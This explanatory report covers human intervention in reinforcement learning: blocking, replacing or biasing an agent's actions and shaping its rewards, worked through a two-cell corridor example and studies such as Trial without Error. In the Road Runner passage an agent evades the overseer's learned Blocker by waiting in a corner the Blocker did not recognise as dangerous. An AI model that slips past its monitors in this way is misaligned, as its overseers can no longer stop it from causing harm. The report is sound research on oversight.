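# Changing an agent's actions or its reward: two ways for people to intervene in reinforcement learning

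## The learning loop and the two points where a person can enter it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action. Engineers have used the method to build programs that play backgammon and Go, to control robots and to assign drivers to passengers in ride-hailing services. In practice, people often intervene while the agent learns, although the textbook description has it learning alone. They can change what the agent does, for instance by stopping an action before it takes effect, or they can leave the action alone and change the reward the agent gets for it.

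Someone who sees a robot heading for the edge of a table could take over the controls, or let it fall and then give it a penalty. Both responses may be meant to teach the same lesson, but they enter the learning calculation at different points, and many of their differences follow from that.

Taylor (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*, points out that an agent does not create its own reward function. Before learning starts, a person chooses the problem, the available actions, the state description and the reward. The interventions discussed here come after someone has specified the task in this way.

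### States, actions and rewards

The usual formal model of such a task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a rule for the reward, and a discount factor. "Markov" means that what may happen next depends only on the current state and action. At each step the agent observes a state s and picks an action a, and the environment returns a reward r and a next state s′. In many tasks the run, or episode, ends when the agent reaches a terminal state, and a new one begins.

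What the agent tries to make large is the return, the sum of all the rewards still to come. Each reward shrinks by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, for every step of delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates the size of the effect. With γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17, so the agent gains slightly by reaching it sooner. With γ = 0, the agent would consider only the next reward.

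The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Its Q-value, Q(s,a), is its estimate of the total discounted reward that follows from taking action a in state s. Q* denotes the true values under the best possible policy. An agent that had Q* could act perfectly by taking the action with the highest value in each state.

### A corridor beside a pit

In a small example task, an agent moves through a corridor with two cells, L on the left and M on the right. A goal, G, is to the right of M, and a pit is below M. The agent starts in L, where it can only move right. From M it can move right to the goal, left back to L, or down into the pit. The discount factor is 0.9.

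| Cell and action | Reward | What follows | Q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, right | 0 | agent is in M | 0.9 |
| M, right | +1 | agent reaches G, episode ends | 1 |
| M, left | 0 | agent is back in L | 0.81 |
| M, down | −10 | agent falls into the pit, episode ends | −10 |

Each value in the last column is the action's immediate reward plus γ times the value of the best action in the next state. The episode ends at the goal or the pit, so Q*(M,right) = 1 and Q*(M,down) = −10. Moving right from L gives no immediate reward but leads to M, where the best action is worth 1, so Q*(L,right) = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Moving left from M leads to L, where the best action is worth 0.9, so Q*(M,left) = 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. This is lower than Q*(M,right) because going left delays the goal by two steps, and each step discounts the reward.

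### How the agent finds the values

The agent starts without this table. In Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, it begins with guesses (zeros, say) and corrects one of them after every step:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

The maximum is over all actions a′ available to the agent in the next state, s′. The target, r + γ max Q(s′,a′), is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action, as the agent currently estimates it. The term in brackets is the difference between the target and the old estimate, and the step size α, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of that difference the agent corrects in one update. If s′ is terminal, the target is r.

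Suppose α = 1 and the agent happens to walk straight to the goal. In the first episode, the step from L to M leaves Q(L,right) at 0, because the target is 0 + 0.9 × 0. The step into G then sets Q(M,right) to 1. In the second episode, the step from L to M uses that value to set Q(L,right) to 0.9, and any later step left from M will set Q(M,left) to 0.81. The effect of the reward thus spreads backwards, one cell per visit. *Reinforcement Learning* shows the same pattern in a grid of three cells with the same discount, where the values 1, 0.9 and 0.81 appear in that order over the first three episodes.

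An agent that always took the action with the highest current Q-value could settle on the first one that earned a reward and never find a better one, so it has to explore. The simplest method is ε-greedy, in which the agent picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the one that looks best. Q-learning provably reaches Q* in a small task like this one if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. But if the agent keeps exploring with ε = 0.1, it will go down into the pit on about one in thirty visits to M, where it has three actions, however accurate its Q-values have become. Many human interventions are meant to prevent harmful exploratory actions like this.

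Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, treats exploration differently. Its update is

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

where a′ is the action that the agent really takes next. (The name spells out the ingredients: s, a, r, s′, a′.) The maximum has gone. If the agent steps from L to M and then, on a random whim of the ε rule, goes down, Sarsa's target for the step from L uses the −10, where Q-learning would have used the 1. Over many episodes the difference is large. An agent that explores one time in ten goes right from M in 28 visits out of 30, left in one and down in one. That makes M worth about 0.617 to it, and so Sarsa's estimate of Q(L,right) settles around 0.555. Q-learning arrives at 0.9 from the same stream of experience. If the agent lets its exploration fade to nothing, both methods end at 0.9.

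Sarsa is on-policy because it estimates the value of the behaviour the agent follows, including any mishaps. Q-learning is off-policy because it estimates the value of the best behaviour even while the agent follows a different one. It can use steps from any source, including old logs, other controllers and a person who picks some of the agent's actions.

### Learning time and exploitation time

A person can intervene during learning time, while the agent still updates its policy from experience, or during exploitation time, when it uses what it has learned and no longer updates. (Writers also say that an agent "exploits" whenever it takes the action that looks best instead of a random one, which happens constantly during learning time too.) In the corridor, an agent that has the right Q-values and has stopped both updating and exploring goes right twice and never falls into the pit, so the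 pit reduces its reward only during learning time.

The standard theory assumes that learning has an end. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) describes the agent's goal in this theory as identifying a best policy efficiently, so an agent that has mastered Go, for example, can stop learning. The paper contrasts this with problems in which the best agents never stop learning. Practice has mostly followed the standard theory. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) calls this habit "train-then-fix" and finds it in TD-Gammon (backgammon), AlphaGo, OpenAI Five (the video game Dota 2) and the controllers that have steered stratospheric balloons and fusion reactors. In each case, engineers trained the policy at length and froze it before use.

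There are exceptions. Cursor Tab, a tool that suggests code to programmers and handles over 400 million requests a day, learns from whether users accept its suggestions, and its makers complete a cycle of release and data collection in one and a half to two hours. Lyft put a driver-matching system into service in 2021 that updated its own value estimates from live results. Behdin and colleagues chose these successes to support their position, and they concede that a frozen policy is fine where a problem is small enough to solve outright, as with checkers. Still, the cases show that learning can continue after deployment. Taylor likewise treats learning, the decision to deploy and later maintenance as separate phases, and leaves open whether the agent keeps learning during maintenance. The phrase "after deployment" is therefore too imprecise for asking what a human intervention does, because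 the answer depends on whether the agent is still updating.

### A program between the agent and its environment

In the basic loop, the agent sends an action to the environment, which returns a state and a reward. Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, put software called a protocol program between the two and let the person act through it. The program exchanges the same signals with the environment as an agent would, taking in a state and a reward and returning an action. Internally, it can consult the real agent and the person as often as it needs to. For example, it might show the person the history so far and the agent's proposed action, and get back either the same action or a different one. The design problem is to write a program that earns more discounted reward from the environment than the agent would earn alone.

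The program can pass every signal through unchanged, which leaves the agent in control, or it can ignore the agent and execute whatever the person chooses. Between these extremes, it can alter one, two or all three of the signals (state, action and reward), which gives seven families of methods. State manipulation changes what the agent sees, for instance by simplifying the description of the world or by running the agent in a simulator until the person judges it ready. The rest of this report focuses on changing the action and changing the reward.

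The framework treats both the agent and the environment as black boxes, so the person can influence learning only through the program. This excludes any method that depends on the agent's learning algorithm, internal representation or settings. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that, as a result, the agent cannot ask the person well-chosen questions and the person cannot tailor advice to what the agent already has in memory. But the same program works with any agent, so an engineer can change the learning algorithm without rebuilding the teaching method.

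The person needs some knowledge of the task, even though the agent is a black box to them. In the paper's examples, the person can recognise when the agent is about to enter a lava pit, and one of the theoretical results assumes that the person has approximately correct Q-values. The researchers used programs instead of live people because a human in the loop would slow training too much. The framework therefore describes where a person could act, but not how well a tired or distracted person would do it.

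To change the action in the corridor, the program intercepts the agent's proposal to go down from M and sends right to the environment instead, so the agent arrives at G with a reward of +1. In the update, r and s′ now come from an action the agent did not propose, and it is no longer obvious whether the agent should enter down or right as a. To change the reward, the program lets the agent go left from M but replaces the reward of 0 with −1. This changes only r. The agent still returns to L, and once it has the right value for L, its target for that step is −1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = −0.19 instead of 0.81.

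A person's judgement can also enter the loop through a learned model. The human reward model, Ĥ(s,a), predicts how much a trainer would approve of action a in state s. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, fitted it to a trainer's signals of approval and disapproval. The prediction can be used to change either the reward or the agent's choice of action. Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, write the options as small changes to a standard algorithm, with a weight β for the strength of the human influence. Reward shaping replaces r with r + βĤ(s,a). Action biasing leaves r and the update rule unchanged, and adds βĤ(s,a) to the Q-values only when the agent chooses an action.

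Suppose β = 1, the prediction is −2 for going down from M and 0 for everything else, and the agent's Q-values are all still zero. Under action biasing, down scores −2 and left and right score 0, so the agent goes down only on a random exploratory step. Under reward shaping, the three actions are tied on the first visit, so the agent has a one-in-three chance of falling. A changed reward can affect the agent's choices only after it has acted at least once, so here the human's opinion has no effect until the agent falls and receives −12 instead of the −10 the pit alone would give.

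Action biasing, though, has to read the agent's Q-values, which violates the black-box condition, so a protocol program could not apply it to an arbitrary agent. Reward shaping and control sharing both meet that condition. In control sharing, the action comes from the human reward model with some probability and from the agent otherwise.

One intervention can change several signals. In the lava example of Abel and colleagues, the program blocks the agent's step into the pit, reports that the agent has not moved, and gives it a reward of −200 or lower. They classify this as changing the action, but it also changes the reported state and the reward.

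## Changing the action: blocking, replacing and biasing what the agent does

A person can change what a learning agent does before or after it chooses an action. Biasing comes before the choice and makes the agent more likely to choose actions that a trainer would approve of. After the agent has chosen, the person can block the action, so that the agent has to choose again, or replace it by sending a different one to the environment. To block, the person only has to recognise a bad action. Replacing requires knowing a better one, and biasing requires an opinion about every action, though a rough one may be enough.

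### Blocking

The protocol program that Abel and colleagues wrote for blocking, which they call action pruning, is a short loop:

1. The agent receives the state s and the last reward, and proposes an action a.
2. The person checks whether a is acceptable in s.
3. If it is not, nothing goes to the environment. The program reports to the agent that it is still in s and has received a large negative reward, and the agent proposes again.
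4. Once a proposal passes the check, the program sends it to the environment.

The agent gets no explicit sign that a person has stepped in. It observes a step from s back to s with a bad reward, just as it would if the environment worked that way.

Suppose the agent in the corridor proposes to go down from M, and the person blocks the action and gives a penalty of −10. The agent stays in M, so once it has learned M's correct value of 1, Q-learning's target for going down is −10 + 0.9 × 1 = −9.1. This is slightly better than a real fall, because the agent can still reach the goal, but far worse than going left or right.

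The penalty is necessary because a reward of 0 for the blocked step would make the target 0.9, and the agent would learn that proposing to jump into the pit is better than going left (0.81). A reward of 0 would be worse in a task where every step has a negative reward until the agent reaches the goal, since the agent could avoid all further negative rewards by proposing the blocked action forever. For the best action to keep the highest value, the penalty reward must be lower than (1 − γ) times the value of the state.

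In a small task, the program can also store each blocked pair of state and action in a table and keep blocking it without the person's help. The person can stop watching after the agent has tried every catastrophic action once. For any list of such pairs, the program guarantees that the agent never executes one of them.

Someone who knows the task well can specify the allowed actions before learning starts. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) defines an action mask as a function that gives 1 for each action the agent may take in a state and 0 for the rest. Engineers have mostly used masks to rule out invalid moves, but a mask can also encode a rule of thumb, or leave only an action that someone has proved optimal. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats masks as one kind of shield, a module that changes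 or rejects unsafe actions at the last moment. Where actions are continuous, like a steering angle, a shield can move the proposed action into the safe range instead of rejecting it. Unlike someone designing a mask or shield, a person who blocks actions live only has to judge the situations the agent gets into, which helps if nobody can list the dangers in advance.

### Replacing

In *SHaRe-RL* (2025), a system for training robots to do industrial assembly, the operator holds down a button to replace the policy's action with their own movements of a hand controller. Operators step in often at first and less as the robot improves. Training converges faster when their corrections are short and specific.

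Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, write the mixture of agent and person that results from replacing as

π_b(a|s) = π_n(a|s) (1 − I(s,a)) + π_h(a|s) G(s)

Here π_n is the agent's policy (n for novice) and π_h is the person's. I(s,a) is 1 if the person would reject action a in state s and 0 otherwise, and G(s) is the probability that the agent proposes an action the person rejects in state s. An action reaches the environment either when the agent proposes it and the person lets it pass, or when the person supplies it after rejecting the agent's proposal.

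The agent that explores one time in ten goes down on one visit to M in 30. If a person rejects only down and always substitutes right, G = 1/30, and the executed actions are right in 29 visits out of 30 and left in one. The value of being in M rises from about 0.617 to about 0.993, although the agent's own policy is unchanged. If the agent has learned nothing from the corrections, it will fall as often as before once the person leaves. What it learns depends partly on whether it records the proposed or the executed action.

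Checking an action before it is executed requires predicting its effects. *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (Akter and Nazaripouya, 2026) does this for an agent that controls capacitor banks and batteries to keep the voltage in a local power network within limits. Before each action takes effect, a power-flow simulation predicts the resulting voltages. If any are outside the limits, a correction module first tries switching the capacitors and then adjusts the batteries. On a standard 13-node test network, the full method had much less severe voltage violations than the baselines. But the "human guidance" comes from a program that imitates an operator's reasoning, so the result is little evidence of how the method would work with real operators.

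### Biasing

Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, tested eight ways to combine a trainer's approval with ordinary reward. The trainer had already finished, leaving a fixed human reward model Ĥ. Two of the eight methods affect only the choice of action. In action biasing, the agent takes

a = argmax [ Q(s,a) + w Ĥ(s,a) ]

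where argmax picks the action with the highest score, and w is the weight that Knox and Stone later wrote as β. In control sharing, p is the probability that the human model chooses:

P( a = argmax Ĥ(s,a) ) = p

With both methods, the agent learns from the result even when the human model has decided the action.

Both w and p are multiplied by 0.98 at the end of each episode. At this rate, the human model's influence halves in about 34 episodes and drops below 1% of its starting value after 228. In the experiments p started at 1, so the human model chose every action in the first episode. Knox and Stone wanted this influence to fade so that the trainer would guide the agent's exploration without changing which policies are best in the end.

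A wrong human model affects the two methods differently. Suppose the agent already has the correct Q-values in M, but the model mistakenly gives left +1 and the other actions 0. Under action biasing with a starting weight w of 1, left scores 1.81 and right scores 1, so the agent turns back. It keeps doing so for 83 episodes, until w falls below 0.19, the gap between the two Q-values. If the model gives the +1 to down instead, the mistake does no harm, because down scores only −9. Control sharing ignores the Q-values whenever it uses the human model. With the same mistake about down, the agent would certainly go into the pit in the first episode, and in the 84th control sharing would still send it there on about 19% of visits.

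The weight in action biasing has to suit the size of the Q-values, unlike p, which is a probability. In mountain car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, some agents started with Q-values of around −120, while Ĥ stayed between −1 and 1. With a weight of 1, Ĥ would be very small compared with those Q-values.

A fixed rate of decay makes sense if all the training comes first. For trainers who step in while the agent is already learning, Knox and Stone made the weight depend on how recently there had been training in similar situations. Each feature that describes the situation has a trace between 0 and 1. While the trainer is active, the traces of the features present rise, by up to 0.2 per step, and at other times all traces decay. The weight is then

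w = c (e · f) / ‖f‖₁

where e is the list of traces, f is the list of current feature strengths, ‖f‖₁ is their sum, and c is the maximum weight. With one feature per cell in the corridor, and ignoring decay, five steps of training in M would give the human model its full weight there and none in L. Knox and Stone also noticed a drawback of control sharing in this live setting. It switches abruptly between two policies, so the agent can do several good and bad things within a moment, and the trainer has trouble giving clear feedback on any of them.

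Biasing becomes blocking when it is strong enough. In *A Comparative Evaluation of Teacher-Guided Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025), a software teacher recommends some actions, and the program multiplies the agent's probability of choosing any other action by a factor between 0 and 1. The factor rises to 1 during training, which ends the teacher's influence. A factor of 0 would block every action the teacher does not recommend.

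### How accurate the person has to be

A biased agent can recover from a trainer's mistake as the bias fades. But if the trainer has blocked the best action, the agent can never discover the mistake, because a stored block stays in place. Abel and colleagues therefore asked what a person with imperfect knowledge can safely block.

Their Remark 3 assumes that the person has an estimate Q_H(s,a) of every Q-value, and that no estimate is off by more than β. (This β is unrelated to the weight in biasing.) The person blocks every action whose estimate is more than 2β below the highest estimate in that state. This never blocks an optimal action, and every action that remains is at most 4β worse than the best.

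The proof takes two lines. Let a* be the truly best action in s, and â the one with the highest estimate. For the first claim,

Q_H(s,a*) ≥ Q*(s,a*) − β ≥ Q*(s,â) − β ≥ Q_H(s,â) − 2β

The first and last steps hold because no estimate is off by more than β, and the middle one because a* is the best action. The right-hand side is the cut-off, so a* passes. For the second claim, let a be any action that passes the cut-off:

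Q*(s,a) ≥ Q_H(s,a) − β ≥ Q_H(s,â) − 3β ≥ Q_H(s,a*) − 3β ≥ Q*(s,a*) − 4β

The second step uses the cut-off, and the third holds because â has the highest estimate.

Suppose that in the corridor β = 0.5 and the person has these estimates for M:

| Action in M | True value | Person's estimate | Error | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | keep |
| left | 0.81 | 1.2 | 0.39 | keep |
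| down | −10 | −9.7 | 0.3 | block |

The highest estimate is 1.2, so the cut-off is 1.2 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.2. The person is wrong about which action is best, but still keeps *right* and blocks *down*. Under a stricter rule that kept only actions within β of the highest estimate, the cut-off would have been 0.7, and the person would have blocked *right*, the only way to the goal.

The guarantee is more useful when β is smaller. Going down is 11 worse than going right, so the rule is certain to block it only if 4β is less than 11, which means the person's estimates must always be off by less than 2.75. If the estimates are less accurate than that, the rule might not stop the agent from moving into the pit.

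Abel and colleagues also state the result more strongly than they prove it. They write that the agent's value is never more than 4β below the best possible, which would cover everything the agent earns from then on. The proof bounds only the loss from a single choice, because Q*(s,a) assumes that the agent acts optimally after the action a, so an agent that keeps making small mistakes can lose much more than 4β.

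The corridor gives a counterexample. Let β = 0.05 and the person's estimates be 0.95 for right and 0.86 for left. Both estimates are within 0.05 of the truth, and both actions pass the cut-off of 0.85. If the agent always goes left from M, it loses 0.19 each time compared with going right, which is within 4β = 0.2. But it walks between L and M forever and earns nothing, when it could have earned 1. The loss recurs every second step, discounted by a factor of 0.81 each time, so the total loss is 0.19 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) = 1.

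In general, a loss of up to 4β at every step can add up to

4β + γ4β + γ²4β + … = 4β / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9, this is ten times the single-step figure. For β = 0.5 it is 20, which guarantees nothing in a corridor where the worst outcome is only 11 below the best. So the rule can prevent disasters, but the agent still has to learn to choose well among the remaining actions.

### Catcher and Taxi, with a program as the overseer

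Abel and colleagues tried blocking in two small experiments in 2017. In both, a program did the blocking, not a person.

The first experiment used Catcher, a simplified relative of the video game Pong. The researchers added a speed limit for the paddle and a large negative reward for breaking it. They ran a standard learning algorithm with and without a program that checked each action against the limit, in 16 trials of 400,000 actions. Blocking helped most at the start. By the end, the unassisted agent had mostly learned to avoid high speeds and performed almost as well, but its total return over the whole period was about five times worse. The researchers call the overall advantage unsurprising, since the program made the penalized action impossible. Less obviously, the blocked agent learned without visible trouble, although from its perspective the game sometimes did not respond to an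 action.

The second experiment used blocking to speed up learning. The agent drove a taxi on a 10 × 10 grid and had to pick up and deliver one passenger. Whenever it tried to drop the passenger anywhere but the destination, the program kept the passenger in the taxi and gave a reward of −0.01. This removed many pointless situations from the task. Q-learning earned substantially more reward with the program. The gain was even larger for R-MAX, an algorithm that explores by building a model of its environment. With blocking, R-MAX had practically solved the task after a few episodes.

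### Four and a half hours of watching Atari

Two members of the same group, with new colleagues, then used human overseers. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) aimed to train an agent without a single catastrophe, which they defined as anything the overseer finds unacceptable even at the start of training. Two of the researchers oversaw the agent in three slowed-down Atari games, watching every frame for about four and a half hours and blocking each catastrophic action before it happened. The agent also received a penalty for each action they blocked.

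The researchers then trained an image classifier, the Blocker, on these decisions to imitate the overseer. The Blocker replaced the overseer for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training, with the game running at full speed. Because a missed catastrophe was worse than a false alarm, they set the Blocker's threshold low so that it would also stop actions that only looked suspicious.

An Atari agent's death does no real harm, so the researchers had to decide what would count as a catastrophe. They chose only events that a player can avert at the last moment, so that the overseer needed no skill at the game.

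| Game | Catastrophe | Response to a catastrophic action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Paddle gets close to the bottom of the screen | Replace it with "up" | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | Agent shoots its own defensive barriers | Same action without firing | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | Agent loses a life on level 1 | Agent must choose again | Deaths per frame down from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

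Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The successes in Pong and Space Invaders came from replacing the agent's actions, and only Road Runner used blocking in the strict sense. In Pong, the researchers also tested the Blocker on agents it had not been trained with, including one that had been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. The Blocker stopped every attempt to enter the zone, and the agents still mastered the game.

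Road Runner was harder because an agent that died at the right moment could replay part of level 1, where points came more easily than on level 2. An early version of the Blocker prevented this until, after 16 million frames, the agent found that it could wait for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen, a position the Blocker did not recognise as dangerous. The death rate then climbed almost to the level without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 training labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

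Saunders and colleagues compared blocking catastrophes to only penalizing them. The overseer blocked every catastrophe for an initial period, after which the comparison agent was free to cause them but received a negative reward for each. In Pong and Road Runner, this penalty was larger than the total reward possible in an episode. Catastrophes became rare, but they did not stop in any of the three games.

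To find out why, the researchers counted how often an agent that had mastered Pong under the Blocker still tried to enter the forbidden zone. It did so about 0.012 times per episode while it was learning. The rate fell to 0.003 with learning switched off, and to zero when the agent also always took its most probable action. Always taking the most probable action while still learning did not help (0.079). The likely cause is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network forgets what it learned earlier as it learns new things. Once an agent stops approaching the danger, it no longer gets reminders of the penalty. The Blocker therefore has to stay on as long as this kind of agent is still learning.

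The larger obstacle was human time. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time a person needs per observation, N is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples, and ρ is the number of observations per catastrophe. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives a little over four hours. But ρ was this low only because an untrained agent runs into trouble all the time. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. An overseer who started with an agent that careful would have needed 110 days to collect the same 120 examples. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, the researchers estimated at least a year.

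Blocking can make examples scarce. In Space Invaders, after the overseer stopped the agent from shooting the left barrier, the agent stayed to the left of that barrier and never reached the other two. Collecting examples for those two barriers would have taken an estimated 70 hours, so the researchers started some episodes with the agent in the middle or on the right.

### Later work with people in the loop

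The Atari overseers could slow the game down, and they only faced dangers they could avert at the last moment. In driving, the person often has to act earlier. To give the person warning, Cai and colleagues' driving simulator projects the agent's proposed action ten steps, or one second, ahead and draws the resulting path on the screen. If the path leads to a crash, the person takes over with a gamepad and replaces the agent's actions for those ten steps.

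In a 12-minute session with a real person in this role, the agent trained for 10,000 steps, and the person controlled 2,900 of them. The agent then drove alone on test roads it had not seen and succeeded in 76% of attempts, compared with 95% for the human expert. The best of the earlier methods reached 46% and needed 4,900 human steps.

The preview is only part of the explanation, because the agent also learns from each takeover that the person's action would be preferable in the next few predicted states. In tests with a program as the driver, the success rate fell from 81% to 42% when Cai and colleagues removed that step. The agent received no task reward, so the experiment shows how quickly an agent can learn from replaced actions, but not how replacing actions combines with ordinary reinforcement learning.

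However, people are inconsistent about when they intervene. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed two operators 100 videos of robots failing at manipulation tasks, five times each, and asked them to mark when they would step in. More than half of the marks differed by over a third of a second from one viewing to another. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds. A delay that long would matter if the robot were about to drop something, though it may not matter if the robot had stalled.

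The effect of such lapses depends on how often the person steps in. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (2025) bounds the number of violations during training by three rates: how often the person overlooks a bad action, how often the person's own action is bad, and how often the person intervenes. As a rough example, suppose an overseer misses 1% of bad proposals, errs in 2% of the steps under human control, and controls 29% of all steps. Bad actions then make up at most 1% + 0.29 × 2%, or about 1.6%, of the steps, which is up to 158 in 10,000. Such oversight would greatly help a learning agent, but it would not meet Saunders and colleagues' standard of zero catastrophes.

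Even a perfectly reliable block gives the agent little information, because it rules out one action without showing which of the others is good. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) studied agents that learn only from such stop signals. In one test, a simulated overseer stopped a lunar lander whenever it came down too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid being stopped learned to stay away from the ground. In the corridor, a similar agent would walk back and forth between L and M forever, never giving the person a reason to block it. An agent that also receives the reward at the goal has a reason to go there, so the result is mainly a warning against using blocks as the only teaching signal. Pronovost and colleagues' remedy is to keep the agent close to an earlier policy that already reflects some knowledge of the task.

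Researchers have also kept trying to train models to do the overseer's job. The system in *UniIntervene* (2026) predicts when a robot is getting stuck and produces a correction based on past interventions, which substantially reduced the number of human interventions during training. Unlike the Atari Blocker, it is meant to reduce slow, unproductive exploration, which its designers found to be a bigger problem than catastrophic failure. A successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), learns alongside the robot when to step in, what to do, and when to give control back, but a human can still take over as a safety backstop.

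## What the agent learns when its actions are changed

An override can prevent an accident without teaching the agent anything about the action that would have caused it. In the corridor, when a person replaces *down* with *right*, the update can credit the reward of +1 to either *down*, the proposed action, or *right*, the executed one. The agent can learn very different behavior depending on which the engineer chooses.

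### Three ways to record an override

In this table, Q(M,down) starts at 0, the step size is 1, and the agent already has the correct value of 1 for going right from M.

| What the person does | What the agent records | Q(M,down) afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces down with right | *right*, +1, goal | 0, its starting value |
| Replaces down with right | *down*, +1, goal | 1 |
| Blocks down, with a penalty of −10 | *down*, −10, still in M | −10 + 0.9 × 1 = −9.1 |

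Crediting the executed action gives the agent accurate information about going right and none about going down. That does no harm here, because Q(M,down) stays at 0, which is lower than the value of going right. But engineers sometimes start all Q-values high so that the agent will try every action. If Q(M,down) started at 2, the agent would propose down on every visit, the person would replace it every time, and nothing would correct the estimate. The error would also spread, because Q-learning's target for the step from L uses the highest Q-value in M. Q(L,right) would rise to 1.8 and then Q(M,left) to 1.62, so even turning back would look better than going to the goal.

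Crediting the proposed action makes down look as good as right. This is correct while the person is there, since proposing down does lead to the goal. An agent that happened to propose down first would keep proposing it, which becomes dangerous once the person leaves. The value of right would stay at 0 until the agent tried it in a random exploratory step.

A penalty removes the tie, whether the person blocks the action or replaces it. If the person replaces *down* with *right*, the agent might record *down* with a reward of 1 − p, where p is the penalty. Any positive p then gives *down* a lower value than *right*, and a p above 0.19 also gives it a lower value than *left*.

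In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) trained agents mainly to stabilize a simulated quadrotor. A program either replaced each unsafe action with a random safe one or moved it to the nearest safe one. They tested four versions of what the agent learned from, which were the proposed action, the proposed action with a penalty, the executed action, and both the penalized proposal and the executed action, with a separate update for each. On average across five learning algorithms with ten runs each, agents that learned from the proposed action with a penalty earned the most reward and needed the fewest corrections. They also earned more reward on average than agents trained without any safeguard.

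Crediting the executed action helped when the program chose the nearest safe action but hurt when it chose a random one. Krasowski and colleagues suggest this is because the agent's own policy is less likely to have chosen a random replacement. The harm was clearest with PPO, an on-policy algorithm, which assumes its data come from its current policy. They therefore recommend using the penalty where possible and crediting the executed action only with off-policy algorithms. Their evidence comes from two simple control tasks overseen by a program, and they warn that an agent might exploit the penalty in other tasks.

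Two recent robot systems credit the human's action. *SmoothRL* (2026) stores human corrections as ordinary experience, because the training target for its critic (the network that estimates Q-values) does not depend on who chose the action. *OHP-RL* (2026) uses the executed human action for the reinforcement learning update and separately trains the policy to prefer that action to the one the person rejected. In the corridor, this would leave Q(M,down) at 0 but still make the agent less likely to choose down.

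### A model of modified actions

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, describe overrides with a modified-action Markov decision process. It adds one element to the ordinary model: an action selection function, P_A(a|π,s), which gives the probability that the environment executes action a in state s when the agent's policy is π. They call π the virtual policy, because it contains only the agent's proposals. The probabilities that P_A produces make up the empirical policy, which describes the executed actions. If the person in the corridor always replaces down with right, then

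P_A(right|π,M) = π(right|M) + π(down|M)

P_A(left|π,M) = π(left|M)

P_A(down|π,M) = 0

Without an overseer, P_A equals π. The function can depend on the whole policy, so it can also describe an overseer who inspects the policy before letting the agent act. It covers accidental changes too, such as damage to a robot's motors.

In an ordinary task, several definitions of the best policy lead to the same answer. When something modifies the agent's actions, they can lead to different ones. Langlois and Everitt compare four objectives:

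| Objective | Algorithm | Next action used in the update | Allows for later modifications? | Allows for modification of the current action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | Evolution strategies | none | yes | yes |
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | the one with the highest Q-value | no | no |
| Virtual policy value | Virtual Sarsa | one drawn from the proposed policy | no | no |
| Empirical policy value | Empirical Sarsa | the one the environment executes | yes | no |

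Evolution strategies try variations of a whole policy and favour those that earn the most total reward. They don't use Q-values or assume anything about what happens between a proposed action and its reward, so they optimise total reward with the overseer's interventions included.

Q-learning looks for values that satisfy

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ E[ max Q(s′,a′) ]

where R(s,a) is the expected reward, E is the average over possible next states, and a is the executed action. P_A does not appear in this equation. An overseer affects how often the agent gets to try an action, but not the reward and next state that follow once the environment executes it. The solution is therefore Q*, the true values for the task with no overseer. Virtual Sarsa replaces the maximum with the value of an action drawn from the agent's own policy. As exploration fades, that action becomes the one with the highest value,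 so virtual Sarsa arrives at Q* as well.

Empirical Sarsa learns from the next action that the environment actually executes, so its values reflect how the overseer's overrides help or hinder the agent. With 10% exploration in the corridor, its estimate of Q(L,right) rises from about 0.555 to about 0.894 if a person replaces every down with right. But these values only account for overrides at later steps. When empirical Sarsa chooses an action, it picks the one with the highest value as if nobody could change that choice.

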